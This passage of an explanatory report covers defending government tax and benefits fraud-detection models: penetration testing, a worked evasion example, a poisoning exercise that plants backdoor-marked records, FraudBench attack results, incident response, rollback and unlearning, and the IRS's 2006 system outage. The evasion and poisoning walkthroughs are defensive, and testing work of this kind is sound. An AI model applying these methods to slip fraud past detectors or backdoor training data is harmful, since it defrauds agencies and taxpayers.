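A change in the stability index, the flag rate or the number of clusters should start an inquiry but not stop the model automatically, because an attacker could otherwise switch the model off by filing enough unusual claims. Solozobov proposes a graduated response, from closer monitoring at low severity to a review of the model or a fallback at critical severity. In his unaltered loan data, ordinary changes alone produced a critical rating every year from 2011 to 2018, so a critical rating should not stop a model without further evidence.

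During the inquiry, the agency can hold payments on the suspicious claims and send a sample of them to reviewers. If the alarm concerns 60 linked claims, the hold delays payment to at most 60 people.

An agency has a much stronger case for stopping the model when it has direct evidence that somebody has altered the model or the data behind it. This could be a reproducible, unexplained change in a planted case's score, or a log showing that an intruder edited labels before the last round of training. Stopping the model could also be justified if reviewers find that it passes many frauds that the frozen model would flag. The decision then depends partly on whether the agency has a sound replacement.

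Successful evasion is usually a weaker reason to switch off the model, because the model may still work on other claims. If a group has learned that refunds just below $2,500 pass, the agency can temporarily send a share of those claims to review. Switching off the model would do little to stop that group, and the agency would lose its main way of finding the 60,000 frauds the model catches each season.

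## Penetration testing of fraud-detection models

Monitoring can detect an attack only after it has begun. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find.

In an ordinary penetration test, testers look for ways into servers, accounts and interfaces. They might guess a caseworker's password or find a web address that returns other people's tax records. They would probably miss the evasion in the earlier worked example, where a worker reported her true wages, invented $12,500 of expenses and received a $2,500 refund. She used her own account and the official form, so no security control failed.

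Testers of a fraud-detection model look for fraudulent claims that it fails to flag. An ordinary penetration test is still needed, because an intruder with a stolen password could edit the labels the model learns from. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange project of the software-security foundation OWASP, includes both kinds of test, along with checks of the model's normal performance. It gives fraud detection as an example of a system that needs testing for evasion, model theft and poisoning.

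### Planning the test

The agency first decides which attackers to imitate. The invented agency from earlier sections might choose two.

| | Organised group | Dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The claim form and the outcomes of its own claims | The model, its features and its threshold |
| Permitted changes | Any entry on the form | Any entry on the form, and up to 50 training records |
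| Query budget | 99 claims, each answered only with "paid" or "review" | Unlimited scoring on a private copy |
| Success | A valid false claim that pays at least $1,000 | The same |

If the group could set up a front company, the testers should also try changing the employer's wage report. A list of permitted changes that excludes this could make the model look safer than it is.

The Fight Fraud Framework, a new catalogue of fraud methods, may help with this step. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes the framework, which the US research organisation MITRE built for fraud analysts and cyber defenders to share. According to SecurityWeek, it adds two tactics to those in MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks: positioning (preparations after a break-in) and monetization (turning stolen access into money). In refund fraud, monetization requires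 a bank account that can receive the payment, so the plan should limit how many accounts the testers may use.

Testers need written authorisation before they submit any false claims. It should name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and the person who can stop the test. If a supplier owns part of the software, the supplier's contract also has to allow the test.

Testers work on an isolated copy of the system that cannot pay claims, send letters or pass records to the real training data. The copy should include the input checks and the record-linking software as well as the model, because a claim that gets past the model may still fail a simple check. It also has to update features that combine several claims, such as the number of claims per bank account. If all 99 test claims name the same account, that number has to rise with each claim, or the test will miss one of the agency's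 best defences.

Testing with invented taxpayer records protects privacy, but these records may lack the unusual combinations found in real ones, and the model may score them differently. One solution is for outside testers to write the attack software and for agency staff to run it on real records inside the agency. The testers then see only what the attacker they are simulating would see. The agency should protect the results as carefully as the records, since a list of false claims that pass would help a fraudster.

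### Searching for claims that pass

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers first attack with full knowledge of the model, if an attacker could realistically have it. If that fails, they use only the model's outputs, then attack a substitute model, and finally try changes that a subject expert would expect to work. They stop when they have spent as much effort as the imagined attacker would.

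The guide's example is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. Attacking the model directly causes no harmful errors. The tester then trains a substitute model on an available collection of horse pictures, and one altered picture that fools the substitute also causes a harmful error in the original. The system therefore fails the test, even though the tester had no access to its internals.

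Under the guide's rule, a system fails once testers find feasible inputs that would cause unacceptable harm, which may sometimes take a whole series of inputs. A fraud model needs to be judged on a series. The hypothetical agency's model already misses 40,000 frauds a season, so the agency learns very little when testers get one more past it.

A better measure is how many flagged frauds the testers can get past the model, and how much money a fraudster would give up by altering the claims to pass. Suppose the testers take 200 fraudulent claims of $3,000 that the model flags. Using the private copy, they find altered versions of 50 that pass, worth $1,800 on average. A well-informed attacker could then get a quarter of these claims past the model by giving up an average of 40% of the money on each. The agency should decide before the test what result it would accept, because it will be tempted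 to excuse a bad one afterwards.

### Fixing the weakness and testing again

The agency might respond to the worker's $12,500 claim by adding 1.5 to the log-odds when expenses exceed 40% of wages. Her claim would then score 0.17, above the threshold of 0.10. If the testers only resubmitted the same claim, they would conclude that the fix had worked.

But she can lower her claimed expenses to $12,000, exactly 40% of her wages. That claim scores 0.04 and pays $2,400, so the fix has cost her $100. A retest should therefore rerun the old claims and also have testers who know about the fix search for new ones that get past it.

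The testers also need to score honest claims before and after the change, which OWASP AI Exchange calls positive testing. The new rule sends some people with real expenses above 40% of their wages to review, and the agency has to decide whether a $100 loss to the fraudster is worth that.

### A poisoning exercise

To test how vulnerable a model is to poisoning, the team adds fraudulent claims labelled "legitimate" to a copy of the training data and retrains the model. Each added claim has a mark, such as a particular filing date combined with expenses that end in 37. The team then measures how many new fraudulent claims with the same mark the retrained model misses.

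It also trains a model on the unaltered copy and scores the same frauds without the mark. These invented results are for 200 test frauds:

| Marked records added | Frauds that pass with the mark | The same frauds that pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 84 | 80 |
| 50 | 130 | 81 |
| 250 | 188 | 81 |

The difference between 80 and 84 may come from random choices in training, so the team should retrain several times at each level. Fifty records clearly have an effect, since the model trained on them misses 50 of the 120 frauds that the clean model flags. The employee in the test plan could insert that many, but an organised group would find it much harder because it cannot set labels itself.

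The exercise can also test the agency's data checks. Staff who do not know the mark run their usual checks on the poisoned copy. If they find 45 of the 50 poisoned records, the team retrains the model with the remaining five to see whether the backdoor survives.

Afterwards, the team deletes the poisoned copy and every model trained on it. It should also compare the hash of the real training file with one taken before the exercise, to confirm that no marked record was added to the file.

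### FraudBench: how the test method changes the result

A test can be very misleading if it handles validity rules badly. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *FraudBench* by attacking the same models under different test methods. They used four public datasets: real card payments, online payments, simulated card payments and Lending Club loans, where the task is to predict default.

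Their main attack was CAPGD, the gradient method from the section on altering claims, against a small neural network. It could change each numerical field by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. They ran it in four ways:

- The attack ignored the rules, and the researchers kept every altered record.
- The attack ignored the rules, and the researchers discarded the invalid records afterwards.
- The attack repaired each record after every step so that it obeyed certain rules.
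- The attack made the same repairs and changed only fields that a real attacker could influence.

A success was a valid record whose prediction changed. The table gives the average number of successes over three runs.

| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Repairs during the attack | Repairs, and changeable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
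| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The real card payments have no row because their publisher had disguised the fields, which left the researchers no meaningful rules to apply.

The loan result depends largely on one formula. A borrower's monthly instalment follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

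A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the loan to $10,300, the instalment must rise to $342.11. An attack that adjusts each number separately will almost never produce the matching instalment, so the filter removes nearly all its records. The repair is to recalculate the instalment after every step.

The network was just as easy to fool when the attack was limited to changeable fields. With repairs alone, 73.2% of the changed predictions belonged to valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in total. The total was almost the same with the limit, but every record was valid, probably because the limit protected fields that the repair did not fix, such as the number of open accounts, which a lender gets from a credit bureau.

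On the online-payment data, the same limit stopped most of the attack. Zeng and colleagues explain that the network relied mainly on fields the payment platform controls, so an attacker who could change only the payment details had little influence over the score. This supports the earlier argument for using information from employers and other third parties. However, an agency can rely on such a result only if the testers correctly judged which fields an attacker can change.

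The researchers also report PR-AUC, which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of positive cases in the data. On the online-payment data, PR-AUC fell from 0.433 to 0.075 when the attack ignored the rules, but none of the successful records were valid. When the attack used repairs and altered only changeable fields, PR-AUC was 0.412.

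Large drops in performance in other studies therefore need careful reading. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* (Kapdi, 2026) reports that the performance of five kinds of model collapsed under ten types of attack on the same online-payment dataset. Without a count of valid records, an agency can learn little from such a collapse about which claims people could file.

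### Choosing between models and defences

The test method can also change which model looks safest. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs only a model's outputs, to compare the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averaged three models' predictions. On the online-payment data, the neural network did best when they kept all the altered records, and XGBoost did best when they discarded the invalid ones. Neither ranking shows how the models would perform against an attack that keeps its records valid throughout.

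Test results also depend on the choice of attack. On the real card payments, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only a model's final decisions. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a tester who had used only Square Attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

The next table gives PR-AUC under attack for each defence. The attack made repairs and changed only the permitted fields, except on the real card payments, where neither applied.

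| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with rules. It helped most on the loan dataset, where it restored the score to about 0.308, the undefended network's score without an attack. The comparison includes only scores under attack, so it does not show how adversarial training affects scores on ordinary cases.

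Clipping, which resets any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit, never helped. The attack changed values by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so clipping could undo little of it. Clipping probably also removed real extremes that help to identify fraud.

The ensemble's results are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues treat it as a comparison between models rather than a defence of the neural network, and it is unclear how they applied a gradient attack to an ensemble that includes decision trees. The results are at least a reason not to assume that several models are safer than one.

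### How far FraudBench applies to tax and benefits

FraudBench provides strong evidence that testers should build validity rules into the attack, but its numbers are a poor basis for estimating how often a tax or benefits model would fail.

None of the data concerns tax or benefits. The researchers ran each main experiment with only three random seeds, used a tenth of each dataset, and kept a fifth of that for testing. This left about ten frauds in each test set of real card payments, which helps explain why the undefended network's PR-AUC varied so much between runs (0.683 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.189).

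The number of successes also doesn't measure undetected fraud, because it includes every changed prediction. Some of the 2,832 may be sound loans that the network came to classify as likely defaults. The loan model was weak to begin with, since a random ranking would score about 0.20 on data where 20% of borrowers default.

The researchers point out that their attack budget is not expressed in money. If work expenses in the invented agency's data had a standard deviation of $5,000, the budget would let an attacker change them by $500. The worker in the example raised her expenses by $3,500, from $9,000 in her first draft to $12,500, so a test with this budget would have missed her final claim.

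The budget also prevents changes of category, which a real claimant can make by ticking a different box. The software represents a choice such as card type as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If no value can move by more than 0.1, the repair always restores the original choice.

The most important gap for agencies is that Zeng and colleagues did not run the rule-respecting attacks on XGBoost alone, because CAPGD does not work on decision trees. An agency that uses boosted trees would need a search-based attack such as MOEVA, which the researchers leave for future work.

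### Tools and guides

Testers can use MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the two identity-check cases described earlier, to choose attacks to imitate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates it monthly. Users can filter techniques by the strength of the evidence behind them. "Feasible" techniques, for example, are those that have worked in a research or academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Much of the recent expansion concerns language models and AI agents, and the first ready-made attack scenarios target chatbots, so an agency will have to write its own scenarios for refund claims.

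The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a free software library for running evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks. It accepts tabular data and works with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. OWASP AI Exchange reviews five open-source tools for predictive models and lists only this one as supporting both tabular data and boosted trees. FraudBench shows why an agency should add the rules of its own claim form before running the toolbox's standard attacks.

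The toolbox is itself a security risk. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a release-tracking page, reports a critical flaw in one component of every version up to 1.20.1, the newest listed. The component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code. Testers should load files only from known sources and only on the isolated copy.

NIST's Dioptra manages experiments and records how testers ran them. In July 2024, SC Media reported its first full release, which tracks every element of an experiment so that others can reproduce the result. NIST has since released version 1.1.0 and is still developing the tool. Dioptra is intended for developers, buyers and auditors, so an agency could use it to test a supplier's model before accepting it.

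OWASP has also published version 1 of an *AI Testing Guide*, which contains 32 tests. The tests for evasion, poisoned training sets and model extraction are the most relevant to fraud-detection models, while many of the others concern language models. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project.

NIST is also drafting a general method for organisations to design their own AI evaluations. Public comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), so the method will probably change.

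### Tests by agencies

It is unclear how many tax or benefits agencies have tested their own fraud models in this way. The Treasury inspector general found that the IRS could not readily show whether its models outperformed the methods they replaced. This is discouraging, because that question is easier to answer than whether the models can withstand an attack.

An agency that has run a penetration test has good reason to keep the details secret, so the absence of published results would not prove that it hadn't tested. But it could safely publish the date of the test, the kinds of attacker imitated, whether the model met the agreed standard and whether a retest followed. Outsiders could then see whether the agency tests its models, without fraudsters learning which claims pass.

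### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows only that the testers, with the knowledge and budget they had, did not get enough false claims past the model to exceed the agreed limit. With few attempts, they can miss a weakness by chance. If a random 1% of one kind of false claim would pass, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even if all 300 fail, the agency cannot rule out a 1% pass rate, which would mean 1,000 undetected claims if all 100,000 frauds in a season were of that kind.

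Fraudsters also repeat the kinds of claims that work, so an average pass rate can understate the importance of one overlooked weakness. OWASP AI Exchange warns that testing tools mostly contain published attacks and may miss new ones.

Testers also learn little from an isolated copy about the officials who review flagged claims, or about whether the real training data already contains a backdoor. The test is more informative when the model fails, because if the copy matches the live system, a valid false claim that passes proves that the live system has a weakness.

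### How often to repeat it

A passed test becomes outdated when the model changes, and retraining alone can change it. After every retraining, the agency can automatically resubmit all test claims that previously got past the model, which takes little staff time. This shows whether old weaknesses have returned but doesn't test for new ones.

A sensible minimum is for testers to repeat the search for weaknesses once a year, early enough to fix problems before the filing season, and again after any change to the features, the threshold or the record-linking software. The poisoning exercise can also be annual unless the agency changes how it assigns labels. If a new law adds a field to the claim form, the agency should test the model before the form goes live, because claimants can falsify the new field from the first day.

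## Switching a model off and restoring it

An agency that suspects an attack on its fraud-detection model can keep using the model, limit it to advice, roll back to an earlier version that it believes is sound, or stop using a model altogether. If the model is limited to advice, officials choose which claims to review, using its score together with simple checks, such as whether the stated wages match the employer's report.

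### When stopping costs more than the attack

On an average day, the hypothetical agency from earlier sections receives 1,000 fraudulent claims and can review 2,000 claims in total. A sound model catches 600 of the frauds. Suppose each fraud is worth $3,000 and a backdoor lets 60 of those 600 through. The figures for the other options are also invented.

| Option | Frauds caught per day | Daily cost of missed fraud |
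|---|---|---|
| Sound model, for comparison | 600 | $1.20 million |
| Roll back to an earlier version | 560 | $1.32 million |
| Keep the compromised model | 540 | $1.38 million |
| Limit the compromised model to advice | 500 | $1.50 million |
| Stop, and select by simple checks | 200 | $2.40 million |
| Stop, and select at random | 20 | $2.94 million |

Switching the model off would cost about $1 million a day more than leaving this backdoor open. Reviewers using simple checks would also examine 1,800 honest claimants a day instead of 1,460.

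If a backdoor let 500 frauds through, the compromised model would catch only 100, and missed fraud would cost $2.7 million a day. Simple checks would then do better than the model, but random selection would still do worse.

The agency will rarely be certain that somebody has compromised its model. Let p be the probability that it is compromised, and a the number of extra frauds that pass each day if it is. A sound model catches m frauds a day and the fallback catches f. Stopping lowers the expected loss only if

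p × a > m − f

With simple checks as the fallback, m − f is 400. If the agency thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack, even a backdoor that let all 600 frauds through would give an expected loss of 300, which is less than 400, so switching the model off would not be worthwhile. Better fallback selection makes it easier to justify switching off a suspect model.

The formula assumes that the agency's decision doesn't affect how much fraud is attempted. If a group files more fraudulent claims because earlier ones passed, the case for switching the model off is stronger, provided the fallback would catch or deter them. The formula also leaves out harm to people whom a corrupted model wrongly flags. If a system refuses claims automatically, a much lower probability of attack could justify switching it off, because no official checks the score before the claimant loses money.

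### Rules agreed beforehand

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, advises organisations to set roles, authority and decision thresholds before an incident. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample division of duties for taking a model offline. The incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. CoSAI wrote the framework for language models and AI agents, but this division of duties suits a fraud model equally well.

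Under one possible rule, the invented agency's head of compliance could roll back or stop the model for up to ten working days if a planted fraud's score fell below the threshold without a new release and a second analyst reproduced the result.

Naming the trigger for switching off the model makes it harder for staff to explain away bad evidence. It also saves time to name the person who decides, and a deputy. With the larger backdoor, three days of argument about who may decide would cost more than $4 million if a clean earlier version was available. The person who decides should not run the team that built the model, because that team has a reason to keep it in use.

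The deadline matters because a temporary measure can easily become permanent. Over ten working days, simple checks miss $12 million more fraud than a sound model would. At the deadline, the head of compliance must restore the model or give written reasons for extending the stop. CoSAI recommends practising such decisions in discussion exercises every quarter.

### Freezing retraining and preserving evidence

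The agency's first step should be to freeze retraining, because another round could train the model on more false records. This causes little disruption, since the current model can keep running while managers decide what to do with it. Staff should also suspend any automatic deletion of old logs.

Next, they copy the evidence. CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including one of the model, before containing the attack, and recording who handles them. A fraud team would need the training snapshots, label-edit logs, threshold settings and versions of the record-linking software. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging the account, role and authentication method behind each action, with session numbers to link related actions. Without these logs, investigators may find the altered labels but not who altered them.

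Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so CoSAI recommends saving their raw outputs. A boosted-tree model normally gives identical features an identical score, so the agency can recompute an old score from the saved model and the feature values it used at the time. The agency needs a saved copy of those values because the database may have changed since. For example, more claims may now name the same bank account.

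Copying may take hours. If the attack is still under way, the agency can hold payment on the suspicious claims in the meantime.

### Estimating when the corruption began

Investigators can score the same confirmed fraud with each saved version of the model. Suppose the agency retrains every three months and reviews claims that score above 0.50:

| Version trained in | Score of the fraud |
|---|---|
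| January | 0.80 |
| April | 0.79 |
| July | 0.58 |
| October | 0.25 |

The model first missed this fraud in October, but the July version's score had already dropped. False records therefore probably entered the data between April and July, so the July version is not a safe choice for rollback. April's small drop could be chance. Investigators should still check the April version's training data for suspicious records before relying on it, because a few false records can be present without visibly changing a score.

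Knowing who supplied the false records also helps. *UTrace* (2024) describes a tool that ranks the organisations that trained a model together by their likely responsibility for a wrong prediction. Its developers tested it on ten poisoning attacks, mostly with ten contributors. The tests used images, malware and text, so the tool is only a possible starting point for agencies that share fraud records.

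### What rollback can and cannot repair

The best version to restore is normally the newest one trained only on data from before the first false record. The agency also has to roll back the data, or the model will learn the same false records again when it is retrained.

Rollback fails when the poisoning began before the oldest saved snapshot. If the agency keeps snapshots for 12 months and the first false records are 18 months old, every saved version may have been trained on them. A patient attacker, like the criminal network in Miller's hypothetical example, could arrange this. The agency would then have to rebuild its data from signed decisions, payment records and random audits, and use a fallback until it had finished.

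An old version may also fail to score current claims properly, for example because a new law has added a field to the form. The agency should run its saved versions on recent claims from time to time to check that they still work.

Rollback does not stop evasion. Any older version with the same tests would also pay the worker in the earlier example who invented $12,500 of expenses. Rollback could even help fraudsters who probed the older version while it was in use.

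### Finding the affected cases

Suppose the version with the smaller backdoor scored 6 million claims over 60 working days. The agency can rescore those claims with a clean version and compare the two sets of flags. Each version flags 120,000 claims, and 108,000 of these are the same.

The clean version of the model flags 12,000 claims that the poisoned version did not, and the agency has already paid them without review. If 30% are fraudulent, that is 3,600 claims worth $10.8 million. Reviewing them all would take the agency's 250 reviewers six working days.

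A different score is a reason to examine a claim but not evidence of fraud. At 30% precision, 8,400 of these 12,000 people did nothing wrong, so the agency should not demand repayment until an official has found a false entry. If the claim was made with a stolen identity, the person named on it never had the money and owes nothing. Officials should examine recent payments first, because the money is more likely to still be in the account.

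Only the compromised version flagged the other 12,000 claims. Officials will have cleared many of them after a delay, but may have refused others because the claimant missed a deadline or could not find a receipt. The agency should contact these people itself, since they have no way of knowing that a corrupted model selected them. An official who had no part in the first decision and does not see the score should review each refusal.

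As well as paying the refund, the agency may need to cancel penalties, compensate people for losses caused by the delay, and tell other agencies to remove any fraud warning they copied. If reviewers cannot handle every case at once, wrongly refused benefit claims should generally take priority over old fraudulent payments, because people who cannot pay their rent are worse off every week they wait and an organised group has probably already moved its money.

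This comparison does not find every error, because both versions may wrongly flag the same honest person or pass the same altered claim.

### Retraining or unlearning

Once investigators have identified the poisoned records, the agency can remove or correct them and retrain the model from scratch. The alternative is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular records. Exact methods guarantee this result, while approximate methods save computing time by adjusting the existing model without that guarantee.

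The saving hardly matters for boosted trees. Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, poisoned 0.01% of the training records in two network traffic datasets. In the smaller dataset, about 69 poisoned records out of 692,080 were enough to make the backdoor in an ordinary XGBoost model work almost every time. They then divided the data into five parts, trained a model on each, and retrained only the model that had learned from the poisoned records. That model's backdoor success rate fell from about 100% to between 1% and 10%.

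This repair took less than a second on the larger dataset, but retraining an ordinary model on all 2.2 million records took only about four seconds. A tax agency's model would take longer to retrain because it has more features and needs more checks, but computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The researchers also knew which records were poisoned and had deliberately put them all in one part. If an attacker's records reached all five parts, the agency would have to retrain all five models.

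Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods on neural networks for images and text, and none consistently matched retraining. Each method had a complete list of the poisoned records and could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training. The simplest method, further training on the clean records, raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7% after an attack meant to lower overall accuracy. It typically failed against attacks on chosen cases, which a fraudster is more likely to attempt.

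Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons: poisoned records move a model's settings further than ordinary records do, and in a direction that training on clean records does not reverse. *MUBox* (2025), another comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack.

However, in *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated backdoors without the original training data. Their method uses a small set of similarly corrupted examples to calculate a correction to the model's weights. This could help an agency that has bought a neural network, such as one that reads receipts, from a supplier that will not share its data. The method does not apply directly to decision trees.

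Investigators may find only some of the false records, and then even retraining can fail. In the earlier tree-leaf example, the agency would have to find at least 81 of the 110 false records to bring the score back above 0.50. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder case in image models, where an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data and the effect remained after researchers removed 80% of those records and retrained. One approximate method removed a backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely against swapped labels.

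An attacker can also exploit unlearning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) showed in experiments on images that a backdoor could stay inactive until the model unlearned certain records. Retraining on rebuilt data is a better choice than unlearning for a fraud model built from boosted trees.

### Conditions for return

Before restoring the model, the agency should find out how the false records got in and close that route. If a thief still has a caseworker's password, they can change the labels again the next day.

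The agency also has to rebuild the training data without discarding too much of it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) compared ways of cleaning image data in which an attacker had changed only the labels. In one test, an established method deleted 20% of every class, while another deleted 6% and produced a safer and more accurate model. At those rates, the invented agency would lose 12,000 examples of known fraud with the first method and 3,600 with the second. Where a signed decision shows the right label, the agency can correct the record instead of deleting it.

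Tests should measure how the retrained model behaves, not how many false records the cleaning found. In Dey and Islam's experiments, one cleaning method ranked suspicious labels better than another but left 2.6 times as much of the attack working. Overall accuracy is also a poor test, because changing 3% of the labels made the backdoor work 99.7% of the time but lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. The agency should therefore try to reproduce the original attack, as CoSAI recommends, and check that frauds carrying the attacker's mark now score the same as those without it.

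The next step is a trial alongside human selection. For five days, the model could choose 200 of the 2,000 daily cases while officials chose the other 1,800 by the fallback method. Reviewers would not know whether the model or an official had chosen a case. At the model's usual precision, about 300 of its 1,000 cases should be fraudulent, with a normal range of roughly 271 to 329. Investigators should also examine frauds that officials found but the model scored low, because a shared feature could point to remaining corruption. The trial cannot rule out a backdoor, since a group may not use its mark that week.

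If the results are good, the model could fill a quarter of the queue for one week, half for the next, and then all of it. CoSAI recommends a gradual return like this, with closer monitoring and senior approval at the main stages. However, if the model finds fraud in 30% of its cases and the fallback in 10%, the agency would miss about 2,500 more frauds, worth $7.5 million, over those two weeks than if it restored the model fully at once. The agency should set the length of each stage in advance and go back a stage if the model fails its tests.

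## Manual fallback while a model is offline

When an agency switches off its fraud-detection model, claims keep arriving and officials need another way to choose which ones to examine. The IRS had to do this for the whole 2006 filing season, after a failed software project left it without its main fraud-detection system. An attack that took the system offline would have had much the same effect on refund screening.

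### How the IRS lost its system for a season

The Electronic Fraud Detection System (EFDS) flagged suspicious refund claims for staff at ten Fraud Detection Centers. In 2002 the IRS began redesigning it as a web-based system, which it planned to launch in January 2005. In October 2004 managers realised that the new version would be late, so they had the old one updated for another season. The main contractor charged $459,718 for this, according to TIGTA's *The Electronic Fraud Detection System Redesign Failure Resulted in Fraudulent Returns* (2006).

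A year later the IRS had no such fallback. The minutes of an August 2005 meeting recorded that the project needed a contingency plan, but nobody wrote one. A manager told the auditors there was no money to run both systems. In November executives decided they could not go back to the old system and would launch the new one despite its known flaws. They shut the old one down on 2 December.

The contractor had promised delivery on 13 January 2006. In December it reported it had loaded half of the year's data, but its own technical staff said loading had not started. Testers recorded 534 problems in January.

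By March, staff could use the old system for research, but it did not screen new refund claims. The IRS abandoned work on the replacement in April and concentrated on restoring the old system for 2007. TIGTA's *Oversight of the Electronic Fraud Detection System Restoration Activities Has Improved* (2007) explains that contractors had to start from the 2005 version and add two years of tax law changes. By 11 December 2006, the IRS had paid three of them about $3.5 million for this work. The system returned to use on 16 January 2007, more than 13 months after the shutdown.

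### How much fraud got through

In 2005 the IRS stopped $412.2 million in fraudulent refunds. By 19 May 2006 it had stopped $93.9 million using other leads from inside and outside the agency. TIGTA took the difference, $318.3 million, as its estimate of the fraudulent refunds the IRS had paid out.

The method, set out in an appendix to the 2006 report, compares a full year with less than five months, so it assumes that the IRS would stop nothing more after 19 May. The $93.9 million figure came from unverified weekly reports that staff compiled by hand.

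The IRS stopped more in total, $188 million for the 2006 filing season, according to TIGTA (2008). The same subtraction with that figure gives a loss of about $224 million, which is within the range of $200 million to $300 million that the IRS gave at a Senate hearing in July 2006, as reported in Government Executive's *Failure of tax fraud detection system worse than estimated* (2006).

TIGTA also assumed that a working system would have stopped as much in 2006 as in 2005, but the totals vary widely from year to year. The IRS stopped $266.4 million in 2003 and $2.11 billion in 2004. TIGTA's estimate would have been $172.5 million if it had used 2003 for comparison, and about $2 billion if it had used 2004.

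Two years later, TIGTA's *An Estimated $1.6 Billion in Fraudulent Refunds Was Issued* (2008) put the fraud that the IRS failed to stop in 2006 much higher, at $894 million. On these figures, the IRS stopped about 17% of the fraud by value without the system. In 2007, with the old system running again, it stopped about 62%, catching $1.2 billion and missing an estimated $742 million.

These percentages leave out fraud that the system would have missed anyway, which may have been considerable. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a later TIGTA audit of returns for 2010 identified 1.5 million potentially fraudulent returns, 92% of which the system had not screened.

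The missing system may not explain the whole loss in 2006, because the IRS also changed its procedures for questionable refunds that year to protect taxpayers' rights. The inspector general, J. Russell George (2008), testified that some of these changes may have made fraudulent refunds harder to stop. The difference between 2006 and 2007 is therefore only a rough measure of the system's value.

### The price of keeping two systems

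The IRS later had the opposite problem when it kept its old system running, with no retirement date, while building another replacement, the Return Review Program. TIGTA's *IRS's Electronic Fraud Detection System Replacement Process Needs Improvement* (2015) estimated that this could cost an extra $18.2 million a year. TIGTA's *The Return Review Program Increases Fraud Detection* (2017) reported that the new program was detecting more fraud, but that the IRS had again delayed fully retiring the old system.

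Running a second system pays for itself if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of losing the main system in a given year, L is the loss that the second system would prevent, and C is its annual cost. With C at $18.2 million, the answer depends on which estimate of the 2006 loss is right:

| Loss from a season without the system | Chance of an outage at which a second system breaks even |
|---|---|
| $224 million | 8.1% a year, or once in 12 years |
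| $318 million | 5.7% a year, or once in 17 years |
| $894 million | 2.0% a year, or once in 49 years |

The calculation favours the second system because it assumes that the system would prevent the entire loss and that the outage would last a whole season. If the outage lasted a tenth of a season, the loss would be about a tenth as large, and outages would have to be ten times as frequent to justify the expense.

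A cheaper option is to keep the old system on standby, with staff updating it for each year's tax law and testing it on recent claims. The $459,718 that the IRS paid for the 2005 season suggests that this may cost far less than $18 million, though the figure covers only one contractor's charges. The IRS would have done well to spend a similar amount again before the 2006 season.

In 2015, TIGTA recommended retiring the old system only after confirming that the new one found every issue the old one did. This is a sensible rule for any agency replacing a fraud-detection model. It would have kept the old system in place in December 2005, when the replacement was still failing its tests.

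A second system gives much weaker protection against poisoning, because the same false records can corrupt both systems. As with rollback, the standby version has to predate those records.

### Choosing claims without the current model

The invented agency from earlier sections can review 200,000 claims in a season. The table shows what it would find depending on how it chose them. The figure for the earlier model is based on the previous section's assumption of 560 frauds a day.

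| Method | Frauds found | Honest people examined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, if sound | 60,000 | 140,000 | |
| Earlier model | 56,000 | 144,000 | May contain the same false records |
| Fixed rules | 24,000 | 176,000 | Fraudsters can learn them |
| Random selection | 2,000 | 198,000 | Misses almost all fraud |
| Officials' judgement | Unknown | Unknown | Slow, and possibly biased |

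Compared with a sound model, fixed rules would miss $108 million more in fraud over a season, and random selection would miss $174 million more, assuming $3,000 per fraud. An earlier model is the best substitute if the agency has one it can trust.

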